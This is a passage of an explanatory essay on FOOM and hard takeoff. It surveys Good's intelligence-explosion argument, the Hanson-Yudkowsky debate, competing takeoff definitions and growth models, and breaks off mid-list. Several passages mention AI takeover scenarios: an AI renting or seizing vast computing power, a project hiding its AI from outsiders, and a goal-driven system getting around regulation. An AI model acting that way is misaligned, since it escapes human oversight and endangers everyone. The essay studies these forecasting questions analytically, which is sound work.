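# FOOM and hard takeoff: how to define them and test them within a time limit

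## Where the ideas of FOOM and hard takeoff come from

FOOM and hard takeoff are informal names for a possible scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems become good enough at AI research to improve themselves or their successors, and their capability then climbs far beyond the human level in a short time. Takeoff is the period of that climb, and a hard takeoff is a very quick and usually abrupt one. The word FOOM imitates the sound of a sudden burst and is not an acronym. It usually means a hard takeoff that comes from recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps to produce the next.

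The idea is about as old as AI research. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (cited in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments by Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician Irving John Good described a specific mechanism in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He said that once a good enough machine was put to work designing a better one, an "explosion" would clearly occur.

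### Good's argument and its missing premise

The version that everyone quotes came six years later, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
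4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute. Step 4 follows from them only if each round of design yields enough gain to power the next, a premise Good left unstated. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to a machine that started at 100, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the machine never reaches 120. Now suppose instead that each gain is a tenth larger than the last. After twenty rounds the machine stands at about 670, and its gains are still growing. In both cases every machine designs a better one, as step 3 requires, but only the growing gains produce anything like an explosion. In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky, who did most to develop the idea, recast Good's argument in these terms, as a question about how fast a mind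 grows by using its thinking to improve its thinking.

Good's argument also has a smaller gap. His machine outperforms any single human, but people design machines in large communities and build on one another's results. A machine could therefore outperform the best engineer without outperforming the whole profession.

Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his forecast but not against his argument, since the argument concerns what happens after the machine exists. He gave no timetable for that. Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word "singularity" for this event, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that Good had captured "the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be a human tool.

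### Yudkowsky: stall or race

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, worked on the missing premise. From 2001 he wrote about "seed AI", a program that could understand and improve its own design. His fullest statement of the idea in those years came in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book published by Yudkowsky's institute, collects the posts.

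The central distinction in Yudkowsky's posts is between getting better at a task and getting better at improving. A sophisticated AI that writes a chess program applies the abilities it already has and is no smarter afterwards. But if it devises a better way of storing and retrieving memories than the one it uses, it can install that method in its own code and approach the next problem with a better mind. Yudkowsky thought this was new in history. Writing and science changed what people knew and how they worked but left the brain itself unchanged, so he objected to calling farming or industry recursive self-improvement.

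A program that can rewrite itself won't necessarily keep improving. A compiler (a program that translates other programs into fast machine code) can compile its own source code, become perhaps 50% faster, and then never improve again. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, modified some of its own rules of thumb, and the new rules made a few more useful modifications before the process stopped. Yudkowsky borrowed the letter *k* from nuclear physics to describe the difference between self-improvement that stops and self-improvement that continues. In a chain reaction, *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. At 0.9994 the reaction dies out and at 1.0006 it grows on its own, although the individual neutrons are no different. An AI's improvements would likewise have to be large enough to keep setting off further improvements.

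He used a simple piece of mathematics to show what closing the loop does. An investor who spends the interest on a bond each year accumulates income in a straight line, *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the yearly payment and *t* is time. An investor who puts the interest into more bonds has a return that depends on the pile so far:

d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives *y* = e^(*mt*) from a starting value of 1.

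Yudkowsky then read history as a series of loops that were still open. Natural selection, pushing with roughly constant force, improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. Those brains, roughly constant over the last ten thousand years, produced knowledge at an exponential pace or faster. If the knowledge now starts to improve the brains, he argued, the process should do one of two things: peter out, because the improvements stop yielding more improvements, or go FOOM. This is the claim of "Hard Takeoff", his post of 2 December 2008. Progress at a speed that humans could comfortably follow would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he called that narrow target the "soft-takeoff keyhole". (The phrase "hard takeoff" was already in circulation. Carl Shulman had used it in the title of a guest post earlier in the same debate.)

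Yudkowsky measured the time an AI might take to develop in computer steps. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10^15 operations one after another in a week and about 10^19 in a century. Yudkowsky thought the range between those two numbers was a small target among all the speeds at which an AI might develop, and that it looks large to humans only because they live on that timescale.

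This argument is weaker than it first appears. The bond equation does not favor fast growth over slow, since *m* can take any positive value and the doubling time can be ten years as easily as ten minutes. The argument therefore has to rest on the reading of history and the counting of steps, and the counting treats the pace of an AI's development as independent of human life. In the early stages that pace would depend heavily on people, who would write the code, run the experiments and build the computers. Yudkowsky granted part of this. He expected humans to push an AI along for some years before it reached the critical point, and he did not believe that any equation could predict what would happen after that.

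He also described ways a hard takeoff could happen that hardly depend on the loop. An AI that was improving slowly might suddenly rent or seize thousands of times more computing power. Or a few last design changes might turn a mediocre mind into a very capable one, as he suspected had happened somewhere between the ancestors of chimpanzees and modern humans. So even the person most associated with both hard takeoff and recursive self-improvement did not think the first had to be a case of the second.

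### Hanson: where would the growth happen?

Hanson expected that sometime in the next century the world economy would move, over several years, to a growth rate a hundred or a thousand times faster. But he doubted that a single project could go from obscurity to control of the world largely by its own efforts. Near the end of the exchange, he called this issue "locality" and identified it as the sticking point.

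Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that secretly uses its tools to improve its other tools until it can suddenly dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed without having dominated any industry. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that small insights accumulate across a community of builders and users.

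Hanson separated an AI's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many smaller pieces that developers can add or swap. If AIs improve mainly by gathering content, and if developers share standards and trade with one another, the whole industry may grow very quickly without any project pulling far ahead. A local FOOM would need architecture to matter most and big architectural insights to come in quick succession. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it only about a million times, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough.

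Hanson also drew on history, pointing out in *Foom Debate, Again* that overall growth has made a sudden and lasting jump only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry, and that the gains were spread more equally each time. Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the origin of life and the origin of human minds, where the newcomer took nearly everything. Both sets of cases are too small to be strong evidence, and Hanson himself called his a "useful if weak" guide.

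On locality, Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it hard to trade the things that matter. Two programs with different designs store what they have learned in different forms, so each can change its own code more easily than it can sell the change to the other. He pointed out that in 2008 someone writing a new AI program could get raw data but no ready-made knowledge to plug in, and he accepted that a drastic change in that situation would alter his conclusion. Developers now routinely build on models that other companies have trained, which weakens this part of his case. His fallback argument still applies. Even if AIs shared everything and improved together, biological humans could not install the improvements and would end up like a country in which nobody can invest. Spreading the growth over many firms and systems would determine which AIs come out ahead, but humans might lose their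 place either way.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were also measuring different things, and they never settled on a common scale. Hanson estimated that an AI going from insignificance to world domination in a week would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in something like economic output. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded wrong. He pictured some years of human effort to reach the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before the AI could build molecular machinery, with the rest of the growth coming afterwards.

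### One word, several predictions

On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky defined "fast" as weeks or hours, as opposed to years or decades. He used FOOM for a level of ability, at which an AI is "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and can quickly deliver what would take humans decades of technological work. Ten days later he used FOOM for the process of increasing in capability, and added that his argument would still hold if the increase took two years. Hanson pointed out that if outsiders noticed the AI after one year, they would have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that a project might keep its secret for two years.

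A high level of capability and a process of rapid self-improvement can each occur without the other. Forty years of steady progress might produce a machine with all the powers in the definition of 1 December, but nobody would call that a takeoff, hard or soft. A program might also improve itself a thousandfold overnight and still be much less capable than a competent engineer.

Later retellings have added to the range of proposed timescales. In Hanson's summary of the claim, a machine in a basement takes over the world in, for example, a weekend. *Foom & Doom 1*, a more recent essay by a writer with some sympathy for the scenario, allows for days, weeks or maybe months. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary for general readers, puts the whole process at between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. Other writers, including Nick Bostrom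 and Paul Christiano, have since proposed their own definitions.

The loose use of the term has practical consequences in 2026, because AI laboratories say that AI does a growing share of their research. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, reported that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to automate that research. Two people may agree about every fact and still disagree about whether FOOM has started. One can say that it has, taking FOOM to mean any loop in which AI helps to improve AI, while the other takes it to mean a small team's program conquering the world within days and can say that events have already taken a different course. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, most AI safety researchers now place that older scenario between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified".

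A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Yudkowsky went part of the way in 2008 by naming outcomes that his analysis ruled out, such as a crudely self-modifying AI that climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. But he set no dates, and without a date a defender can always say that the AI has only paused. A takeoff claim that events could test has to state five things:

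1. The quantity that rises, with its starting level and the level it must reach. Economic output and skill at AI research are different quantities and may grow at very different speeds.
2. The rate of the rise and how long it must last, so that a single jump like the compiler's does not qualify.
3. Whether the rise must come without warning, and which observable event would count as a warning.
4. What humans may still contribute while the loop runs, whether ideas, experiments or new computer chips.
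5. The time window: the event that starts the clock, and the point after which the claim has failed.

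## Choosing which definition of takeoff is being claimed

The main definitions of takeoff differ in their start point, their end point and what they measure. Some measure what AI can do, and others measure its effect on the world. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) calls these capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff. Either can be faster than the other. Regulation and caution might hold back the use of very capable AI for decades, so that the economy changes slowly while capabilities improve quickly. Or regulation might keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until a system with its own goals gets around the rules, and then the impact would arrive much more suddenly than the capabilities did.

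### Bostrom: clock time from human level

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, measured takeoff in ordinary calendar time. His clock starts when a machine roughly matches the general intellectual ability of a representative adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country. It stops at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellectual ability of humanity. Bostrom fixed both yardsticks at 2014, so that later improvements in people's own abilities would not move them. He sorted takeoffs by length:

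- Fast: minutes, hours or days.
- Moderate: months or years.
- Slow: decades or centuries.

Bostrom's bands are based on what people could do in the time available. Over decades, governments could train experts, negotiate treaties and drop approaches that failed. Over months or years, they could use existing institutions and security systems but not build new ones. Within hours, they could take only simple or pre-planned actions, which Bostrom compared to opening the case that holds a president's nuclear launch codes. Takeoffs lasting weeks fall between fast and moderate and have no label in his scheme, although Yudkowsky counted a three-week takeoff as fast in 2008.

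These bands are separate from Bostrom's forecast. He acknowledged that nothing in history resembles a fast or moderate takeoff but still thought that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, uses the same three bands and expresses doubt about the argument for explosive growth.

Bostrom's definition suits questions about how long people would have to react once human-level AI exists, and it doesn't require predicting when that will be. But its start and end points are both hard to identify. A system can beat every professional at some tasks and fail at others that an ordinary adult finds easy, so there may be no particular day on which it "matches" the adult. The end point is unclear because "vastly" has no number attached and nobody has measured humanity's combined intellect. A machine good enough at hacking or weapons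 design could also be dangerous without reaching the start point.

### Christiano: which doubling comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that avoids judgements about intelligence. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes his definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within "a complete 4 year interval" before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast.

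At about 3% growth a year, close to the recent rate, world output doubles in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. A "complete" four-year doubling is one that ends before the one-year doubling begins. Without this requirement, any one-year doubling would sit inside a four-year doubling, and every takeoff would be slow. A third possible outcome is that output never doubles within a year, so no takeoff happens in this sense.

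Christiano's slow takeoff would still be fast, since an economy that doubled in four years and then in one would be changing faster than any in history. "Slow" here means that weaker AI systems have already transformed the world by the time the strongest ones arrive. In an Astral Codex Ten review of Davidson's work, Scott Alexander pointed out that, oddly, AI is more capable throughout a "slow" takeoff than a fast one, because a curve that starts to rise early lies above one that stays flat and then shoots up.

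On the AI Impacts page, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues applied the test to estimates of past world output and found only two apparent fast takeoffs. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. Records for both periods are sparse. The industrial revolution was a slow takeoff by this standard.

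Davidson turned the test into a ratio by dividing each doubling time by the next. He called ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow, leaving ratios between 2 and 4 unlabelled. In the historical series he used, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and the five since then had ratios below 2. A fast takeoff would therefore be a sharper break with the recent past than industrialisation was.

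### The case against measuring output

Kokotajlo has also argued that world output is the wrong thing to measure. AI capability affects growth only after a delay. Any loss of human control over AI would also come after a delay, and there is no reason to expect the two delays to match. It could become too late to do much about the danger while the growth figures still look normal.

Kokotajlo compares takeoff to European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until about 1850. He offers this only as a precedent, and it is easy to criticize, since an empire is not much like a computer program. His hypothetical cases are more persuasive. Suppose a new technology takes several years to spread through the economy, while research speeds up sharply soon after powerful AI appears. The public could have years of warning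 from profitable, weaker systems, and output growth could still jump from 3% to 300% without pausing at 30%. Or suppose the first system clever enough to overpower its opponents costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It could win quickly and yet be too expensive to transform the economy for years, so the takeoff would count as "slow" by Christiano's test.

The test can also give no answer. Yudkowsky has said he expects growth of around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, in which case neither doubling happens.

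The way statisticians measure output can also hide large differences in technology. If AI can help make half of a $100 basket of goods, making that half ten times cheaper cuts the basket's cost to $55, and making it ten thousand times cheaper cuts the cost to slightly over $50. Davidson's growth model has a similar limit. In it, unlimited thinking by AI would raise output only about fourfold if the stock of equipment and the level of technology stayed the same. He agrees that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities do.

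*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes a related complaint that AI may improve steadily for years while it makes up a tiny part of the economy. Its effect on output would then show up late and all at once. A reply gives a numerical example. Suppose AI can fully replace human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, total output first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. The takeoff is slow because this four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling. But if AI output grew tenfold every year, the total would double in a year that began with AI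 producing only an eighth of what humans did, with no four-year doubling before it.

So the complaint holds only if AI output grows more than about threefold a year, at least in this simple model. Kokotajlo's objection is harder to answer. It is a strong reason not to use output as an alarm or a stand-in for danger, although output remains a good measure for questions about the economy.

### Davidson: from a fifth of the work to all of it

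Davidson wanted a measure of capability that still had some connection to the economy. In Davidson's summary of the report, takeoff is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. Several words in that sentence have special meanings:

- A *cognitive task* is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. It includes a plumber's work in diagnosing a leak and choosing a repair, but not turning the wrench.
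- The *percentage* weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020.
- *Readily* means that organisations could profitably make the switch within a year if they made it a priority. They need not have done so.
- *Automate* means that there is enough computing power to run as many copies as it would take to replace the human workers. A single brilliant system that nobody can afford to copy does not qualify.

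Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. He thought that AI could reach 5% through one or two isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, and that by 50% it might already have transformed the world. About half of the $100 trillion world economy goes to pay for labour, so AI at the 20% mark could add roughly a fifth of that half, or $10 trillion a year.

The period Davidson measures ends close to where Bostrom's begins. Davidson chose it because he thought the bigger disagreement was about the run-up to human-level AI. He guessed that the period Bostrom measured would take less than a year. Someone who predicts a three-year takeoff and someone who predicts an eight-month takeoff may therefore be describing the same future.

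The three-year figure is Davidson's median forecast from 2023. He gave a 10% chance that takeoff would take less than about four months and a 10% chance that it would take more than twenty years. To produce this forecast, he estimated that training AI at the 100% mark would require about 10,000 times as much effective computing power (adjusted for better algorithms) as training AI at the 20% mark, then simulated how fast developers would achieve that increase. He thought AI at the time could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, and his model's median date for AI that could do them all was 2043. These figures are the results of one detailed model from 2023, not a current estimate.

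His forecast also changes with the kind of work. For tasks in software and hardware research alone, his median was longer, at five years. He expected AI to take over this research sooner than other work, but the five years also start sooner, when AI can do 20% of the research and has had little effect elsewhere. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson guessed that the world would need about ten years to go from actually using AI for 20% of these tasks to using it for more than 95%, provided that the AI does what people want.

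This definition does not depend on a single machine crossing a single threshold, and it covers years in which AI could already have large effects. However, it is hard to measure. *Is there a public tracker depicting at what dates AI has*, a forum question from a reader who wanted to know where AI stood on Davidson's scale, shows this difficulty. The list of tasks is also fixed at 2020, so it omits tasks the economy has created since. The 100% threshold gives the last few tasks too much influence. If AI did 98% of the work for fifteen years but could not do the rest, takeoff would still count as unfinished long after most people considered it over. Davidson warned that capability measures like this one risk being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model".

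### Cotra: years of progress at the old pace

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra looks at progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace of discovery and improvement over about the last twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in those fields. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year brings from then on.

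On the fast view, AI first improves itself to far beyond human ability within a few months, while physical technology hardly changes. Centuries of progress then arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback becomes strong only after AI has automated chip factories and the rest of its physical supply chain, so the world takes several years to become unrecognisable and there are physical signs beforehand. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect AI to speed up progress by a factor not much above 1, because they think it will help research modestly or only make up for a slowdown that would otherwise have come. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also forecasts the size of the speedup, saying that AI able to replace human researchers would probably squeeze decades of progress into years or months.

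This measure is directly relevant to power. A country with a six-month lead in AI could probably impose its will on everyone else if that lead became a century's lead in weapons, but it could not if the lead stayed at six months.

Old-pace years are difficult to count, though. An engineer can track the price of a battery, but there is no agreed way to add a year of progress in materials science to a year of progress in robotics. The measure also misses an AI that does its damage through computer networks or persuasion while physical technology advances at its old pace. Because the measure is a rate, the claim also has to include how long the high rate lasts. AI companies and their evaluators publish figures for AI R&D acceleration that apply the same kind of ratio to progress in AI itself, which could be very fast while Cotra's number remained at 1.

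### Bensinger: three terms in order

None of these measures involves self-improvement, which is what most people associate with FOOM. Rob Bensinger, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky, has proposed three terms that bring it in one condition at a time:

1. *Rapid capability gain*: AI goes from fairly low impact to astronomically high impact in a short time.
2. *Hard takeoff*: rapid capability gain that is also discontinuous, meaning that it includes a jump well above the earlier trend.
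3. *Intelligence explosion*: a hard takeoff that happens through recursive self-improvement. Bensinger treats FOOM as a synonym for this.

Yudkowsky defines the end points more concretely. AI starts out able to do moderately interesting things that do not decide the world's future, and ends up able to destroy the world. He avoided the word "subhuman" because AI passes the human level at different times in different areas.

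The ladder is useful because people often argue for one rung and then claim a higher one. Evidence that AI is improving very quickly supports rapid capability gain, but it doesn't show a jump or that AI caused the improvement. However, Bensinger didn't specify how long "short" is, so a prediction that uses his terms still needs a time limit from another source.

Bensinger's usage is also not universal. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, uses FOOM as more or less a synonym for hard takeoff and doesn't require self-improvement. It also reports that Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff. That forecast is consistent under Good's original definition of an intelligence explosion, which requires no sudden jump, but contradictory under Bensinger's, which counts every intelligence explosion as a hard takeoff.

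### One takeoff, several verdicts

Here is an invented history. On 1 January 2030, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. The share climbs without any jump above its trend, and AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. On 1 January 2042, the share reaches 100% and a single system matches Bostrom's representative adult. In reality these two events would probably happen on different dates, since professional work is a higher bar than matching that adult. On 1 September 2042, a system reaches strong superintelligence.

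World output depends on how soon businesses and governments adopt the available AI systems, so the same systems could lead to fast or slow growth.

| Year | Output growth, late adoption | Output growth, early adoption | Old-pace years of physical technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 to 2039, each year | 3% | 3% | 1 |
| 2040 | 3% | 10% | 1 |
| 2041 | 5% | 15% | 1.5 |
| 2042 | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 2043 | 40% | 40% | 10 |
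| 2044 | 100% | 100% | 50 |

The next table applies each definition to this history.

| Definition | What to compare | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human level (1 January 2042) to strong superintelligence (1 September 2042) | 8 months | Moderate |
| Christiano, late adoption | Growth over the four years before the first one-year doubling (2044) | 67% | Fast |
| Christiano, early adoption | The same | 121% | Slow |
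| Davidson, ratio of doubling times, late adoption | The doubling that ended as 2044 began, against the doubling during 2044 | 10.2 years to 1 year | Fast |
| Davidson, ratio of doubling times, early adoption | The same | 3 years to 1 year | No label |
| Davidson, share of tasks | 20% (1 January 2030) to 100% (1 January 2042) | 12 years | Slow by his 2023 forecast |
| Planned Obsolescence | Old-pace progress after full automation | 62.5 years in three calendar years | Close to Cotra's slow view |
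| Bensinger | Whether capability jumped above its trend | No jump | Not a hard takeoff, so not FOOM |

Davidson set no official cutoffs for fast and slow takeoff on his main measure. Twelve years counts as slow here because in 2023 he thought there was only about a 20% chance that takeoff would last more than ten years.

The two Christiano rows illustrate Kokotajlo's objection. Every system has the same abilities on the same dates in both versions, but the verdict differs because businesses in one version start using AI seriously a year or two sooner. The table omits Bensinger's lowest rung, rapid capability gain, because its verdict depends on how impact is judged. Someone who judges impact by what AI could do would start counting in 2030 or before and see more than twelve years of gradual change. In the version with late adoption, someone who judges it by what AI has actually done would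 start around 2041 and see an upheaval.

### Which definition suits which question

Bostrom's measure, the time from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, suits a government that wants to know how long it would have to respond after human-level AI appears. It works better with a number of months than with his labels of slow, moderate and fast, and with a list of specific tasks in place of "human level" and "strong superintelligence". Christiano's test, or a similar measure of growth, suits an official who cares about jobs, tax revenue or investment. Davidson suggests the time it takes for annual growth to go from 5% to 20%, which is simpler to explain. Neither growth measure is a reliable warning of danger.

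Davidson's share of tasks is the right measure for questions about how quickly AI could go from being a useful assistant to replacing people. For claims about AI companies improving their own systems, the right version is the one restricted to AI research, because that work drives the feedback loop and the rest of the economy may lag years behind. Cotra's old-pace years suit arguments about military advantage or how strange the world could become within a politician's term of office.

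A claim about FOOM needs both Bensinger's ladder, to identify which conditions the speaker has in mind, and one of the other measures, to supply the dates and amounts. "There will be a hard takeoff in the 2030s" specifies little beyond the decade. A checkable claim would be closer to "Within twelve months of AI being able to do all the AI research tasks that people did in 2026, physical technology will begin to advance by at least ten old-pace years per calendar year, and will continue to do so for three years, mainly because AI is improving AI."

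## Deciding what counts as fast and sustained growth

A claim that names a quantity and its end points must also say how the quantity rises between them. "Fast" describes a rate and "sustained" describes how long it lasts, but neither word requires acceleration. If AI made research ten times faster and it then stayed at that speed, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses this example to warn that AI research could become dangerously fast without any explosion. FOOM also requires improvements to keep speeding up later improvements.

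### The growth equation

Many mathematical models of a takeoff start from one line:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

*A* is capability, *t* is time and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* measures how strongly today's capability feeds into further improvement, so that doubling *A* multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^*r*. Yudkowsky's investor, who puts the interest from a bond into more bonds, is the case *r* = 1. There are three regimes:

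- *r* below 1: capability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- *r* equal to 1: every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth.
- *r* above 1: each doubling is shorter than the one before, and the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Mathematicians call the date at which capability becomes infinite a singularity.

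The table shows capability in each regime when it starts at 1 and *k* is 1 a year.

| Time elapsed | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 years | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 years | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 years | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

After a year the highest figure is less than a quarter above the lowest, and a slightly different *k* would remove that gap. With *r* = 0.8 and *k* = 1.25, capability after one year is 3.1, the same as in the explosive case. After three years it is 16, compared with 98 in the explosive case. One year of fast growth is therefore almost no evidence about which regime a laboratory is in. Good monthly data would help, since the percentage growth rate falls by a sixth over the first year when *r* is 0.8 and rises by a quarter when *r* is 1.2. But measures of AI capability are rarely precise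 enough to show such changes.

Whether progress accelerates can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the usual rating for players. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength, where strength means the odds of winning. The same progress is therefore linear in Elo and exponential in strength, and neither scale is obviously the right one. A claim that capability will "accelerate" is incomplete without a specified scale.

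Some scales can reach infinity after only a small improvement in ability. If a machine stops making mistakes at a certain kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its success rate only rises to 100%. Ord thinks this is somewhat true of the time horizon, a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, which is far short of unlimited intelligence.

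### Why the length of each round matters

Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The models are supposed to fit only for a while, as an exponential fits the early growth of a population that later runs out of food. Ord wanted to know which conditions produce the most explosive curves, and the answer differs from what the growth equation suggests.

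In the growth equation, anything faster than exponential reaches infinity on a finite date, but this isn't true of every equation. If the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* × log(*A*), capability eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date. Such a rate could arise if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of AI researchers. In smooth equations like these, the range of cases between exponential growth and a singularity is very narrow.

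The band becomes much wider once the model includes the fact that AI improves in rounds. Someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one, and Ord calls the time for one round the generation time. If it stays at six months, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability can never reach infinity. This holds even if the gain in each round is the square of current capability, a rule that produces a singularity in the smooth equation. Starting from 1, capability would rise to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million within two and a half years, but it would remain finite.

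A singularity requires rounds of improvement whose length shrinks quickly towards zero. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described such a case in 1985, in which AIs do research that doubles the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the AIs then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit and there is no singularity, even if every round brings a huge gain. Under Ord's theorem, the lengths of the rounds must add up to a finite total and the gains must add up to an infinite one.

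In practice, some minimum generation time seems very likely. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better training process for a large model takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but improving the scaffold without changing the model soon stops helping. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would start at its human-driven exponential rate, speed up while AI shortens the generation time, settle at a much faster exponential rate once that time reaches its minimum, and finally level off.

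Suppose a capability measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under the usual equation, that pattern would point to a singularity. But if the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, capability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and would never become infinite. Ord concludes that measurements over a finite period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the equation. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

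For a claim with a deadline, the generation time matters more than the theorem about infinity. A forecast of a thousandfold gain in capability within a year depends only on reaching a finite level by then, whatever the curve would do later. If each round takes six months, only two rounds fit in the year, and each would have to multiply capability by about 32.

### Adding up the feedback loops

Economists can test for acceleration without forecasting the whole growth curve. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if human labour, computing power for training and all other outside inputs stayed fixed. If it would, they call the process a self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that goes to infinity in finite time.

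The test uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser raises a harvest by 0.3%, the elasticity is 0.3.

The simplest version of their model has two feedback loops. Both start from algorithmic efficiency, which is high when developers need little computing power to train an AI system of a given ability. In the first loop, past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. Elasticities multiply along each loop, and the products for separate loops add.

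Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% more algorithmic efficiency directly raises the pace of discovery by 0.5%. The same 1% also raises AI capability by 0.8%, and each 1% of capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.5%. This second loop contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the total is 0.9. Since 1% more efficiency raises the pace of discovery by less than 1%, percentage growth slows. Now suppose AI becomes more useful in research, so that 1% more capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.7%. The second loop's contribution rises to 0.56 and the total to 1.06, above 1, so percentage growth accelerates. When the elasticities are constant, this total is the *r* of the growth equation.

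Money can add further feedback loops. Better AI earns revenue, the revenue buys chips, and the chips help train better AI. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition that covers several fields of research as well as this financial loop. They find that together these channels can offset diminishing returns to ideas. Cunningham and colleagues expected the wider economic loops to work more slowly and left them out of their estimate for 2026.

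### 15% needed, about 9% found

To put numbers into the test, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged it into three factors whose product must exceed 1.

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed that each was roughly tripling every year, which gives 1.
2. The response of research effort to AI capability was the unknown.
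3. The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency came out at about 6.5. They took it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and from how that score rises with training compute.

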